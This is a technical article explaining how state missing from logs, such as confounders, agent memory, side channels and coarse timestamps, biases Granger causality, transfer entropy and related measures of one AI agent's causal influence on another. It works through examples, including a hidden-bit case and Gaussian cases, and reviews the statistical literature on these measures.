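# How Unlogged State Biases Measures of One AI Agent's Causal Influence on Another

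## Causal influence between agents and what a log leaves out

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions in some environment. Many recent agents are language models that call tools and send each other messages. When several agents work in the same environment, researchers and operators often want to find out whether one of them changed what another did, for instance to assign credit for a joint result or to reconstruct an incident. They usually have to rely on a log, meaning whatever record of the run is available to them.

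Several statistics use a log to estimate how much one agent (the source agent) influenced another (the target agent). Granger causality and transfer entropy both start from how well the source agent's past predicts the target agent's next step. The social-influence reward, a training signal for groups of agents, compares the target agent's predicted behaviour across the actions the source agent could have taken. Unlogged state, which is anything that affected an agent or the environment but is missing from the log, can make any of these measures high when there is no influence or low when there is.

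### Influence and prediction

The usual formal model of cooperating agents with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021) presents it alongside the basic definitions of causal inference. At each step, every agent gets an observation that depends on the environment's state but may not reveal all of it. The agents then act, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and all the actions together. Two other features matter for logs. Each agent carries internal state from step to step, such as a conversation history or a file of notes. Each agent also has a stochastic policy, which is a probability distribution over actions given what the agent has observed and remembers, so the same inputs can lead to different actions.

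Call the source's action at some step A and the target's action at the next step B. The influence of the source on the target is a difference between two probabilities:

P(B = b | do(a)) − P(B = b | do(a′))

The expression do(a) stands for an intervention that sets the source's action to a, whatever the source would have chosen. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition using a structural causal model, in which each variable has a function that computes it from other variables and from background factors with some probability distribution. The intervention replaces the function that produced the source's action with the constant a and leaves every other function unchanged, so the target's policy and the environment's dynamics stay the same.

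This definition averages over situations. If the source's action makes the target more likely to stop in half of all situations and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half, the difference is zero. Only a comparison within each kind of situation would show the effect.

Prediction is a different quantity, P(B = b | A = a), the share of logged steps with action a on which the target went on to do b. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write out the gap between the two for an agent's action and its reward. Applied to a target's action, with u for the values of a hidden variable, their formulas read:

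- P(B | A = a) = Σ P(B | a, u) P(u | a)
- P(B | do(a)) = Σ P(B | a, u) P(u)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The logged steps with action a over-represent the situations in which the source tends to choose a, while an intervention leaves the frequency of each situation unchanged. If u is independent of the source's action, the two lines are equal.

The gap can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients have an age score spread evenly between 0 and 1. A physician gives treatment 0 to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to the rest. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their score is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, so treatment 0 is better for any positive Δ. If Δ is 0.2, records without the ages show that none of the patients on treatment 0 recovered, while 25% of those on treatment 1 did. If every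 patient had received treatment 0, 40% would have recovered, compared with 20% if every patient had received treatment 1.

### Graphs, paths and identification

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first is an input to the function that computes the second. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct effect, while drawing one only allows for an effect.

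A confounder is a common cause of the source's action and the target's behaviour. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a driving model that learns to accelerate because the car alongside moves, when the real reason to accelerate is that the light has turned green. The light is the confounder, and if it is missing from the data, one car's start looks like the cause of the other's.

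A mediator is a variable on the causal path from cause to effect. If the source agent writes a file and the target agent reads it, the file's contents are a mediator, and any effect that passes through them is real influence. The effect may also pass through other agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an action's effect on an outcome that passes through a chosen set of agents, but leaves to future work whether it can be recovered when confounders are unobserved.

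A collider is a common effect of two or more causes, and selecting on it can create a dependence between them. Suppose two agents each make an error in 10% of runs, independently, and a run fails if either of them errs. An operator keeps only the logs of failed runs. In those logs, the second agent erred in 10% of the runs where the first one did, and in every run where the first one did not. The agents have no effect on each other, and the strong negative dependence comes entirely from keeping only the failed runs.

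A backdoor path is a chain of dependence between two variables that starts with an arrow into the supposed cause. The simplest is A ← Z → B, with Z a confounder. In Ghosh's model of several agents, a longer path runs from one agent's action back to a hidden intent that the agents share, forward to the other agents' actions, and from there to the next state of the environment. Holding Z fixed closes a path that runs through Z as a confounder or mediator. A path through a collider is closed at the start, and holding the collider (or something it affects) fixed opens it. Adding every available variable to a regression is therefore unsafe. An analyst who controls for the shared file in the example above, for instance, will remove the influence she set out to measure.

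A causal quantity is identified if it can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Identification fails when two systems with different influence would produce the same data. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives a small example with a single agent, which looks for a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. During training, the floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. In these mazes, an agent that follows the floor behaves identically to one that follows the pill, so no number of recorded runs will separate them. The researchers therefore set a feature of the maze at random and recorded which end the agent chose. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) states the general problem that, with unobserved confounding, many contradictory causal explanations can fit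 the same observed distribution.

### What logs omit

OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for software traces. The April 2026 copy of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, whose status was still "Development", requires a trace of a model call to include the names of the operation and the provider, and the model's name if available. It recommends recording token counts and the sampling temperature. Input messages, system instructions, output messages and tool definitions are all "Opt-In", partly because they are likely to contain personal data. A trace can therefore follow the convention and include the number of tokens that the source read without any of the text. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the project's site, directs readers to a separate repository for later versions, so these defaults may have changed.

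For a study of influence, the omissions fall into six kinds.

- The source's inputs: its system prompt, the documents it retrieved, the results its tools returned. Two agents that read the same web page share a cause, and the log may show neither of them reading it.
- The target's memory. A target may act now on a note it wrote forty steps ago, so a log of its last few messages gives a poor account of its next one.
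- The state of the environment, such as the contents of a repository, a queue of jobs, or a price. Agents respond to these all the time without any message that mentions them.
- Side channels, meaning routes between agents that the log does not cover. A scratch directory is enough. If the source writes there and the target reads, the log is missing a mediator, and the influence is real even though the recorded messages show no trace of it. If a third agent writes there and both read, the missing thing is a confounder.
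- Random seeds. Independent random draws in each agent's policy only add noise. Draws that two agents share, because someone started both from one seed, are a common cause like any other. OpenTelemetry's convention calls for the seed only when the request contains one.
- Weight updates. If the agents learn while the log is running, their policies drift, and a shared trainer or a shared reward can move both at once. The convention identifies a model by name, so if a provider changes the weights and keeps the name, the calls before and after look alike.

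Some of this is easy to store. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study how to compare language models from usage logs. They observe that prompts, retrieved documents and tool traces can often be kept as fixed inputs, which leaves the model's own sampling as the remaining randomness. Their logs have a confounder, since the difficulty of a code repository may affect both which assistant a developer picks and whether the patch works. They assume, though, that this hidden user state affects the model's output only through the recorded context. They restrict that assumption to single-round, stateless generation and say that it generally fails in repeated or adaptive interaction. Agents that exchange messages over many steps interact repeatedly, so the assumption does not cover them.

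### Hidden from the agent, hidden from the log

Partial observability creates two problems for measuring influence, though research on agents often treats it as one. The agent may lack information that the log contains, and the log may lack information that the agent has. Bareinboim and colleagues call the division between observed and unobserved variables "agent-specific". For example, one robot may be unable to work out where it is in a building, while another with better sensors can determine its position almost exactly. Someone reading the log is another observer, with their own set of observed and unobserved variables.

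Unlogged state that the source agent could not see is often harmless. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, consider phone apps that send people health prompts. A user's mood affects how they respond, but the app never measures it and picks prompts with probabilities that depend only on recorded variables. Among users with the same record, mood therefore does not affect which prompt is sent, so the comparison between prompts is unconfounded. The hidden state makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

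The main danger is state that the source acted on but the log omits. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, study this problem: the recorded agent chooses its actions from its own sources of information, and the analyst has only what the recording system captured. In one of their examples, a self-driving system learns from cameras above intersections. Suppose that tired drivers have more accidents and also drive more slowly. The cameras do not capture tiredness, so anyone relying on a naive model of the footage would conclude that driving fast is safe. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) considers a confounder available only to the policy that generated the data, and states that identification is impossible if the confounding can take any form.

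If the source's memory is not logged, even a complete record of the environment would not show whether the source influenced the target. The source may be acting on something it saw an hour ago, and the target may have seen it too.

### The hidden-bit example

In a small example of the problem, the environment draws a fresh bit Z at each step, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The source's action A copies Z with probability 0.9 and is the opposite otherwise. The target's next action B also copies Z with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent of the source's. Neither agent sees or responds to the other. The log contains A and B but not Z.

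The two actions agree when both agents copy correctly or both err, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So in the log, the target plays 1 after 82% of the steps on which the source played 1 and after 18% of the steps on which the source played 0, a difference of 0.64. The target's action is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the source's action reduces that uncertainty to about 0.68 bits, so the mutual information between the two actions is about 0.32 bits.

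If we force the source to play 1, Z is still a fair bit, because the intervention doesn't change the environment, and the target still copies Z with probability 0.9. The target therefore plays 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Forcing the source to play 0 also gives 0.5, so the influence is zero and all of the 0.64 comes from the backdoor path through Z. If the log included Z, we could see this directly, because the target plays 1 on 90% of the steps where Z is 1, whichever action the source took.

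A longer log would make the estimate of the logged difference more precise, but even after a million steps it would be close to 0.64, not zero. The size of the difference depends on how strongly both agents depend on the bit. If each copied it with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the logged difference would shrink to 0.04. In a simple version of Hu and Wager's case, the source would ignore Z and flip its own coin. The difference would then vanish, even though Z would still drive the target and would still be missing from the log.

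Two variants show what cannot be determined from the log. The first has no hidden bit. The source flips a fair coin to choose its action, and the target copies that action with probability 0.82. Every logged frequency is the same as before, but the influence is now 0.64. The second variant restores the hidden bit, which the source copies as in the original. The target favours the bit's value but is less likely to play an action if the source has just played it, as an agent might be when two workers should not take the same job. When Z is 1, the target plays 1 with probability 0.55 after the source plays 1 and 0.95 after the source plays 0. When Z is 0, those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.45.

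| System | P(B = 1) after logged A = 1 | P(B = 1) after logged A = 0 | P(B = 1) under do(A = 1) | P(B = 1) under do(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit drives both agents, no influence | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No hidden bit, target copies source | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Hidden bit drives both agents, target avoids source's action | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the last system, the source's choice changes the target's probabilities by 40 percentage points at every step, whatever the value of Z. The confounding has an equal and opposite effect on the logged association, so the source and target appear independent in the log.

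## Granger causality when a common driver is not recorded

Granger causality is a test for measurements taken over time. One series Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's next value. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and its formal version to the economist Clive Granger. For two agents, the series might be the number of files each one edits per minute, or the score a classifier gives each of their messages.

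A test that relies on causes coming before their effects can still wrongly show that one agent influences another, because a common cause can reach one agent before it reaches the other.

### The test step by step

Write Aₜ for the source's value at step t and Bₜ for the target's.

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts Bₜ from the target's own past (Bₜ₋₁, Bₜ₋₂ and so on, up to a chosen number of lags). Note the variance of its errors, called the residual variance.
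2. Fit another regression that also includes the source's past (Aₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₂ and so on). Note its residual variance.
3. Divide the first variance by the second and take the natural logarithm.

F(A → B) = ln [ var(errors from own past) / var(errors from own past and source's past) ]

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) gives this log ratio as the standard measure. It is never negative, since an extra predictor cannot make the best linear fit worse, and it is zero when the source's past does not improve the fit. If other series were logged, the analyst includes their pasts in both regressions, which gives conditional Granger causality. For Gaussian data, the statistic is exactly twice the transfer entropy.

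To check whether a positive value could be due to chance, the analyst multiplies it by the number of logged steps and compares the product with a chi-squared distribution. With one added lag, the 5% threshold is 3.84.

### What the regressions have to include

Granger's own definition requires much more than two regressions on the logged data. In *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components*, Geiger, Zhang and colleagues (2015) distinguish Granger's "ideal definition" from "practical Granger causal analysis". Under the ideal definition, the predictors cover the whole rest of the universe, or at least the relevant part of it. In the practical version, the analyst regresses the present on the past of the available series and interprets the coefficients causally. Elvira calls the missing assumption causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include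 every relevant driver.

Logs of agents rarely meet this condition, since they often omit what the agents read, what they remembered, and the state of their environment. Even with a complete log, the analyst would have to leave out some series and might drop the common cause. A regression model of n series with p lags has p × n² coefficients, so 50 series with five lags need 12,500, and few runs are long enough to estimate that many.

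### A Gaussian example

Suppose that an unrecorded quantity Z takes a fresh value at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It might be the latest change in a price that both agents watch. The source reacts after one step and the target after two. Each adds independent noise of its own, e and f, also with variance 1:

- Aₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + eₜ
- Bₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + fₜ

Neither agent appears in the other's equation, so setting A from outside would leave B unchanged at every later step. The influence is zero.

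When the log contains only A and B, the target's own past does not help predict Bₜ, because each value of B depends on a different value of Z. The residual variance of the first regression is therefore the full variance of Bₜ, which is 1 + 1 = 2. The source's previous value, Aₜ₋₁ = Zₜ₋₂ + eₜ₋₁, contains the same value of Z as Bₜ. Their covariance is 1 and the variance of Aₜ₋₁ is 2, so the regression coefficient is 1/2. Adding the source's past reduces the residual variance by 1²/2 = 0.5, to 1.5. No other lag contains Zₜ₋₂, so adding more lags does not reduce it further.

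F(A → B) = ln(2 / 1.5) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

In the other direction, Aₜ depends on Zₜ₋₁, but the latest value of Z that appears in the target's past is Zₜ₋₃, so the statistic is zero. A real one-way influence would give the same pattern. With only 20 logged steps, the false influence would pass for significant, since 20 × 0.29 is about 5.8, which is above the threshold. If the log had included Z, both regressions would have had a residual variance of 1, and the statistic would have been zero in both directions.

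The size of the error depends on how much of the agents' behaviour comes from Z. If Z has variance s², the false coefficient is s²/(s² + 1) and the statistic is ln[(s² + 1)²/(2s² + 1)]. The coefficient is 0.8 and the statistic about 1.02 when s² = 4, and they fall to 0.2 and about 0.04 when s² = 0.25.

The same driver can also hide real influence. Suppose the target also responds to the source, so that Bₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + cAₜ₋₁ + fₜ. The regression coefficient on Aₜ₋₁ is then c + 0.5. If c is −0.5, because the target does less when the source does more, the coefficient and the Granger statistic are both zero, even though raising A by one unit lowers B by half a unit. If c is 0.5, the coefficient is 1, twice the true effect.

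### The agent that reacts first looks like the cause

In the Gaussian example, the false influence runs from source to target only because the source reacts to the unrecorded driver sooner. Swapping the two reaction times reverses the direction of the false influence. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (Meng, 2020) describes the same effect with a hidden series that reaches one recorded series after two steps and another after four. The false influence appears at a lag equal to the difference between the reaction times, so the series reached first predicts the other one two steps ahead.

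Such differences between AI agents have ordinary causes. A small model returns an answer sooner than a large one. One agent may check a job queue every minute and another every ten, or one may have to wait for a person to approve each action. An analyst who ranks agents by how strongly they Granger-cause the rest may end up ranking them by speed.

When both agents react to the hidden driver at the same moment, the result depends on whether the driver has any memory. The table gives the statistic for four versions of the example, all with the variance of Z set to 1.

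| Source reacts after | Target reacts after | Hidden driver | F(source → target) | F(target → source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 steps | Fresh value each step | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 1 step | Fresh value each step | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 step | 1 step | Fresh value each step | 0 | 0 |
| 1 step | 1 step | Slow drift (correlation of 0.9 from step to step) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (Arai, 2019) states that common inputs which arrive simultaneously do not produce a false directed result. That holds for the third row, where the inputs, like Arai's, are uncorrelated over time. In the last row, the state partly persists from one step to the next, so each agent's past is a noisy reading of the current state and helps predict the other agent. Most of what agents react to, such as a failing build or a backlog of jobs, lasts longer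 than one step.

A persistent hidden driver can produce a large error. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a hidden series with a persistence of 0.9 drives two recorded series after one step, the first with strength 0.5 and the second with strength 0.8. The first recorded series has an effect of 0.1 on the second, and the second has no effect on the first. A regression on the two recorded series alone estimates the first's effect on the second at 0.08 and the second's effect on the first at 0.35, which reverses the order of the two influences.

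### Coarse timestamps and noisy records

The results so far assume that the log's timestamps are correct. If the logging system stamps each record on arrival and the source's records arrive one step late, both agents in the Gaussian example appear to react to Z at the same time, and the false influence disappears. If the source's records arrive two steps late, the false influence runs from target to source, with a statistic of 0.29. A two-step delay can also reverse a real influence, since a target that follows the source by one step then appears to lead it.

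Accurate timestamps can still hide an influence completely if they are too far apart. Let the source's values Aₜ be independent draws with variance 1, and let Bₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + fₜ. If the log records every step, the statistic is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the log records only every second step, the statistic is zero because the log omits the value of A that influenced each recorded B.

With more agents, sparse sampling can also change which agents appear linked. Elvira notes that if each step of a model depends only on the step before, sampling every m steps preserves that form but raises the coefficient matrix to the m-th power. For example, if one agent affects a second and the second affects a third, each after one step, and none depends on its own past, then sampling every second step replaces the two real links with a single link from the first agent to the third. The first agent does affect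 the third, but only through the second.

A logged variable can still be a hidden confounder if it changes between records. Jahn, Karnik and Schulman (2025) point out in *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* that coarse time resolution can cause latent confounding even when the data include all relevant variables. For example, if a log records a price once an hour and two agents react to a spike that begins and ends between readings, the spike is an unrecorded common cause.

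Unlike an unrecorded driver, noise in the records mostly hid real influence in Elvira's simulation. Agents' messages are text, so the analyst has to turn them into numbers before running a regression, and every scoring method makes errors. Elvira simulated a chain of five series, in which each series affects the next with a coefficient of 0.6, and ran the test on 500 noisy steps. Without noise, the test found all the true links. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2, it found only 38% of them, because the estimated coefficients shrank to between 0.13 and 0.19. Precision (the share of reported links that are real) fell only from 0.99 to 0.94.

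In other arrangements, noise in the log creates apparent influence where there is none. Suppose a target's state drifts slowly, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from step to step. A source reports that state one step later with unit noise and has no effect on it. If the target is logged exactly, the statistic from source to target is zero. If the log adds unit noise to the target's series, the source's reports provide extra information about the target's past state, and the statistic rises to about 0.02. This value is tiny, but it would usually be statistically significant with a thousand logged steps.

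A noisy record of the common driver removes only part of the bias. In the Gaussian example, suppose the log contains Z plus noise of variance 1, and the analyst adds this series to both regressions. The residual variances are then 3/2 and 4/3, and the false statistic drops from 0.29 to ln(9/8), or about 0.12.

### Partial Granger causality

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since their electrodes pick up only a few of the signals in a brain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2008), in *Uncovering Interactions in the Frequency Domain*, proposed partial Granger causality as a way to remove the influence of inputs that nobody recorded. It needs at least one more recorded series, C. The analyst predicts the target and C from the same past values and takes the errors of both predictions, ε for the target and η for C. If an unrecorded input hits the target and C at the same moment, the two errors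 are correlated, so she subtracts the shared part from the target's residual variance:

adjusted variance = var(ε) − cov(ε, η)² / var(η)

She does this once without the source's past and once with it, then takes the log ratio as before. Barrett and colleagues show that this is the same as adding the current value of C to both regressions of the ordinary conditional test.

We can use that form to see what the correction would do in the Gaussian example. Let C be a third agent that also reacts to Z, with unit noise and no link to the other two agents.

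- If C reacts at the same time as the target, its current value is a noisy reading of Zₜ₋₂. The false statistic falls from 0.29 to 0.12.
- If C reacts as fast as the source, the useful reading is in its past, which the conditional test already includes. Both tests give 0.12.
- If C is slower than the target, neither its past nor its present contains Zₜ₋₂, and both tests give 0.29.

The correction beats the conditional test only when some recorded series reacts at the same time as the target, and even then it removes only part of the error. Barrett and colleagues state the limit more generally, saying that the correction can be effective only for hidden inputs that affect all the modelled series roughly equally. The main simulation by Guo and colleagues met this condition almost perfectly, because the latent variable had the same weights in all five series, and the correction recovered the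 true links. They report that it also did well in more general cases. They single out one failure of the conditional test, a real link it missed, but this is weak evidence of how well the correction removes false links.

Conditioning on the current value of C can also create a false influence, because that value can be a collider. Suppose that the source influences C but not the target, and that an unrecorded shock affects both C and the target. With every component at variance 1, the ordinary test correctly gives zero for source to target. If the analyst conditions on the current value of C, the source's last action helps predict the target, because she can use it to infer how much of that value came from the shock. The partial statistic is then ln(10/9), about 0.11.

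The original work on partial Granger causality reported negative values of the statistic, although a log ratio of this kind should not go below zero. Roelstraete and Rosseel, in *Does partial Granger causality really eliminate the influence of exogenous inputs* (2012), called this a serious flaw. They simulated the original toy model again and rejected the proof that negative values can occur. But they upheld the main conclusion that partial Granger causality removes hidden influences better than conditional Granger causality, at least when the analyst judges significance by resampling the data. Because they used the same toy model, their result does not show how well the method handles hidden inputs that reach different series at different times or strengths.

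Arai raises the more basic objection that partial Granger causality removes what the target shares with C, while a false influence from source to target comes from hidden inputs that the source and target share. Arai's alternative allows the target's noise to correlate with the source's noise one step earlier, and tests whether the source's past still helps predict the target after accounting for that correlation. The test worked in Arai's simulations, which assume that the hidden input has no memory and that the target never affects the source. It also needs the source to have some persistence of its own. In the Gaussian example the source has none, so its last value and its last noise term are the same number, and no regression can separate their effects.

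### Which methods assume the driver away

Elvira treats a hidden common driver as a different kind of failure from noise or sparse sampling. Noise and sparse sampling distort the form of the model, and a more flexible model can sometimes absorb the distortion. A hidden driver changes what information the analyst has. The tutorial's running example is a breathing rhythm that drives both heart rate and blood pressure. If only heart rate and blood pressure are recorded, the test may show a link between them, even though changing one would not change the other.

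Newer methods for larger data sets often keep the same assumption, including two that Elvira names, Lasso-VAR and PCMCI. Lasso-VAR fits all the regressions at once, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. PCMCI first picks a small set of likely causes for each series, then tests each link while holding the likely causes of both ends fixed. Both can handle many recorded series, and PCMCI can also use nonlinear tests, but neither can control for an unrecorded one. tsFCI and LPCMCI drop the assumption. They can mark a dependence as possibly due to a hidden common cause, though they do not recover the hidden series or its links. For someone with a log of two agents, marking the dependence this way may be the most accurate answer available.

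The tutorial's own method is a state-space model, which includes the unrecorded series as part of a hidden state and estimates the links within that state. In one experiment, Elvira removed the middle series from the five-series chain and generated 50,000 steps. Granger causality and PCMCI both found the two true links between recorded series, but both also added three direct links that do not exist. More data made one false link look stronger, raising its test statistic from 19.1 at 2,000 steps to 799.8 at 50,000. A state-space method called GraphEM recovered the whole chain, including the missing series.

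That result comes from a single run, and the missing series was a mediator, not a common driver. GraphEM was also given the correct number of hidden series and the exact relation between hidden state and records. When Elvira gave it one series too few, it could not recover the missing one. Without such knowledge, many state-space models with different links fit the same data equally well, and a penalty that favours fewer links only selects one of them. Knowing which links are impossible can rule out some of these models. For instance, an operator who is certain that two agents have no channel between them can fix the coefficient for that link at zero before fitting the model.

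## Transfer entropy computed from agents' logs

Granger causality works on numbers and detects only linear dependence. Many of an agent's actions are choices between categories, such as which tool to call or whether to approve a change. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, applies to categories as well as numbers and can detect any form of dependence. An unrecorded common cause biases it just as it biases Granger causality, and it can also be zero even when every action of the source changes what the target does.

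### Definition and link to Granger causality

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If the target takes action b with probability p(b), the entropy of its action is H(B) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b), in bits. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit. If the target takes one of the two actions 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(B | C) is the average uncertainty about B that remains after learning C.

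Transfer entropy is the drop in uncertainty about the target's next step when the analyst adds the source's past to the target's own past:

T(A → B) = H(Bₜ | B's past) − H(Bₜ | B's past, A's past)

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, point out that transfer entropy from A to B is a conditional mutual information, I(Bₜ; A's past | B's past). It is the average information that A's past gives about B's next action once B's own past is known. It is never negative, and it cannot exceed log₂ n bits if B has n possible actions. The analyst has to choose how much of each agent's past to include, and including too little of B's can inflate the result.

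Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, derived the exact relation to Granger causality. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance and equals ½ ln(2πe × variance) in nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If we put the residual variances of the two Granger regressions into the definition of transfer entropy, the constants cancel:

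T(A → B) = ½ ln [ var(errors from own past) / var(errors from own past and source's past) ] = ½ F(A → B)

The false Granger statistic of 0.29 in the Gaussian example therefore corresponds to a false transfer entropy of 0.14 nats, or 0.21 bits. As with the Granger statistic, unlogged state can also reverse the apparent direction of influence or make the measured transfer entropy of a real influence exactly zero.

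*Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the equivalence between the two measures to extend a penalty for correlated series from one to the other. For example, suppose the target's next value is the source's current value plus noise, and the source's value and the noise each have variance 1. If the two agents' current values are uncorrelated, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. If their correlation is 0.9, the transfer entropy is only 0.13 bits, even though the source affects the target just as strongly, because the target's current value already accounts for most of the variation in the source's.

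Transfer entropy and Granger causality can disagree when the data are not Gaussian. Suppose the target's next value is the square of the source's last value plus noise, and the source's values are symmetric around zero. Granger causality computed by linear regression is then zero, while the transfer entropy is positive. Barnett and colleagues note that the reverse cannot happen, because a nonzero Granger causality implies a nonzero transfer entropy.

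This generality makes transfer entropy harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues warn that simple estimates, which divide the data into bins and count, often fail to converge to the right value, and they knew of no general formula for testing significance. Counting also biases the estimate upwards. With five equally common types of message, one step of history and 1,000 logged steps, the estimate for two completely independent agents will average about 0.06 bits. With ten types, it takes about 10,000 steps to bring the bias down to the same level. Analysts often shuffle the source's record many times and compare the original estimate with those from the shuffled records. This comparison accounts for chance, but it can't distinguish real influence from a common cause, because shuffling destroys the dependence that either one produces.

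### Conditioning on the other sources

Lizier and colleagues call the pairwise form defined above "apparent" transfer entropy. An analyst can also condition both entropies on the pasts of other series, so that their influence is not mistaken for the source's. When the added series include every other cause of the target, Lizier and Prokopenko call the result "complete" transfer entropy in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008). Other researchers call the conditional form causation entropy.

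In the hidden-bit example, Z drives both agents. Each action depends on a new bit, so the target's past doesn't help predict its next action. The pairwise transfer entropy is therefore 0.32 bits, the same as the mutual information between the two logged actions, even though neither agent affects the other.

When the log includes Z, the uncertainty about the target's action given Z is 0.47 bits, and also knowing the source's action does not reduce it. The conditional transfer entropy is therefore zero, which is correct. If the logged bit for Z is right only 90% of the time, conditioning on it leaves a false transfer entropy of 0.09 bits.

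The same thing happens in networks of Gaussian series. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives both pairwise and conditional transfer entropy for tree-shaped networks, in which several series can share a parent. The pairwise form produces many false links, while the conditional form recovers the tree.

Space physics has an example with real data. Substorms are short disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field at high latitudes, and magnetic storms are longer disturbances of the whole field. An earlier study used pairwise transfer entropy and found information passing from substorms to storms. Runge, Balasis and colleagues (2018), in *Common solar wind drivers behind magnetic storm—magnetospheric substorm dependency*, repeated the analysis with measurements of the solar wind, which drives both. In the 2001 data, the substorm index gave 0.0353 nats of information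 about the storm index 20 minutes later, beyond what the storm index's own past gave. Accounting for the vertical component of the interplanetary magnetic field cut this to 0.0089, and also accounting for the solar wind's pressure and speed cut it to 0.0010, which was indistinguishable from zero. The 2008 data showed the same pattern.

With about 18,000 samples, the false link was highly significant until the analysis included the solar wind drivers. Satellites measure the solar wind, but an operator who did not store the documents that two agents read has no equivalent series to add. Runge and colleagues caution that unobserved variables could still explain any link that survives, and they consider the absence of a link the safer conclusion. That may be reasonable for the storms, but it is less so for agents, because a hidden variable can make a strong influence vanish from the statistics.

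### An influence with zero transfer entropy

Suppose the source picks 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. The target holds a private bit K, set by its own fair coin toss at each step. Its next action is the exclusive or (XOR) of K and the source's action, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A reviewer would behave like this if an unrecorded setting determined whether it followed a recommendation or did the opposite.

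Changing the source's action changes the target's action at every step, whatever the value of K. Yet in a log without K, the target plays 1 half the time, whether the source played 0 or 1. The target's uncertainty is therefore 1 bit with or without the source's past, so the transfer entropy is zero. Once the analyst conditions on K, the source's action determines the target's action, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

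K has no effect on the source, so it is not a confounder and there is no backdoor path to close. For the same reason, an experiment does not help if the analyst only looks at averages. The target plays 1 with probability 0.5 under both do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), so the average effect is also zero. The effect appears only when the analyst compares the two actions at the same value of K.

The cancellation is exact only if K is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If K is 1 in 40% of steps, the transfer entropy is 0.03 bits, and if it is 1 in 10% of steps, 0.53 bits. Estimation error in a short log can hide the lower figure. If the target instead draws K once and keeps it for a whole run, an analyst who includes the source's last two actions and the target's last action can work out K from the previous exchange and recover the full 1 bit.

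### Does transfer entropy measure a flow?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, use XOR to argue more broadly that transfer entropy does not measure information flow from one process to another. They define this flow as information in the second process's present that was caused solely by the first process's past.

In one example from James and colleagues, a series X consists of fair coin tosses, and each value of Y is the XOR of the previous X and the previous Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. Neither the past of X nor the past of Y alone gives any information about the next Y, but together they determine it. An analyst who started from X instead of Y could just as justifiably credit the same bit to Y's past. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to both pasts jointly and that transfer entropy wrongly attributes it to X.

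Their other example has three series. X and Y are fair coin flips, and Z is the XOR of the previous X and the previous Y. Pairwise transfer entropy to Z is zero from both X and Y, although together they determine Z completely. Conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit from each, which adds up to 2 bits about a variable that contains only 1.

They argue that the trouble arises because conditioning on a variable does not subtract its influence. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two inputs provide about an output into redundant information (available from either), unique information (available from only one) and synergistic information (available only from both together). The mutual information between one input and the output is that input's unique information plus the redundant information. Conditioning on the other input removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic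 part. Unique information might be a better measure of flow, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it.

How much this matters depends on the question. If the question is whether the source changed what the target did, 1 bit is a fair answer in the two-series example, since flipping X always flips the next Y. The dispute is over how to divide the credit. James and colleagues assume that a nonzero transfer entropy implies some kind of influence. This holds in their examples, which have no hidden variables, but not in the hidden-bit example, where transfer entropy is 0.32 bits even though the source has no influence on the target.

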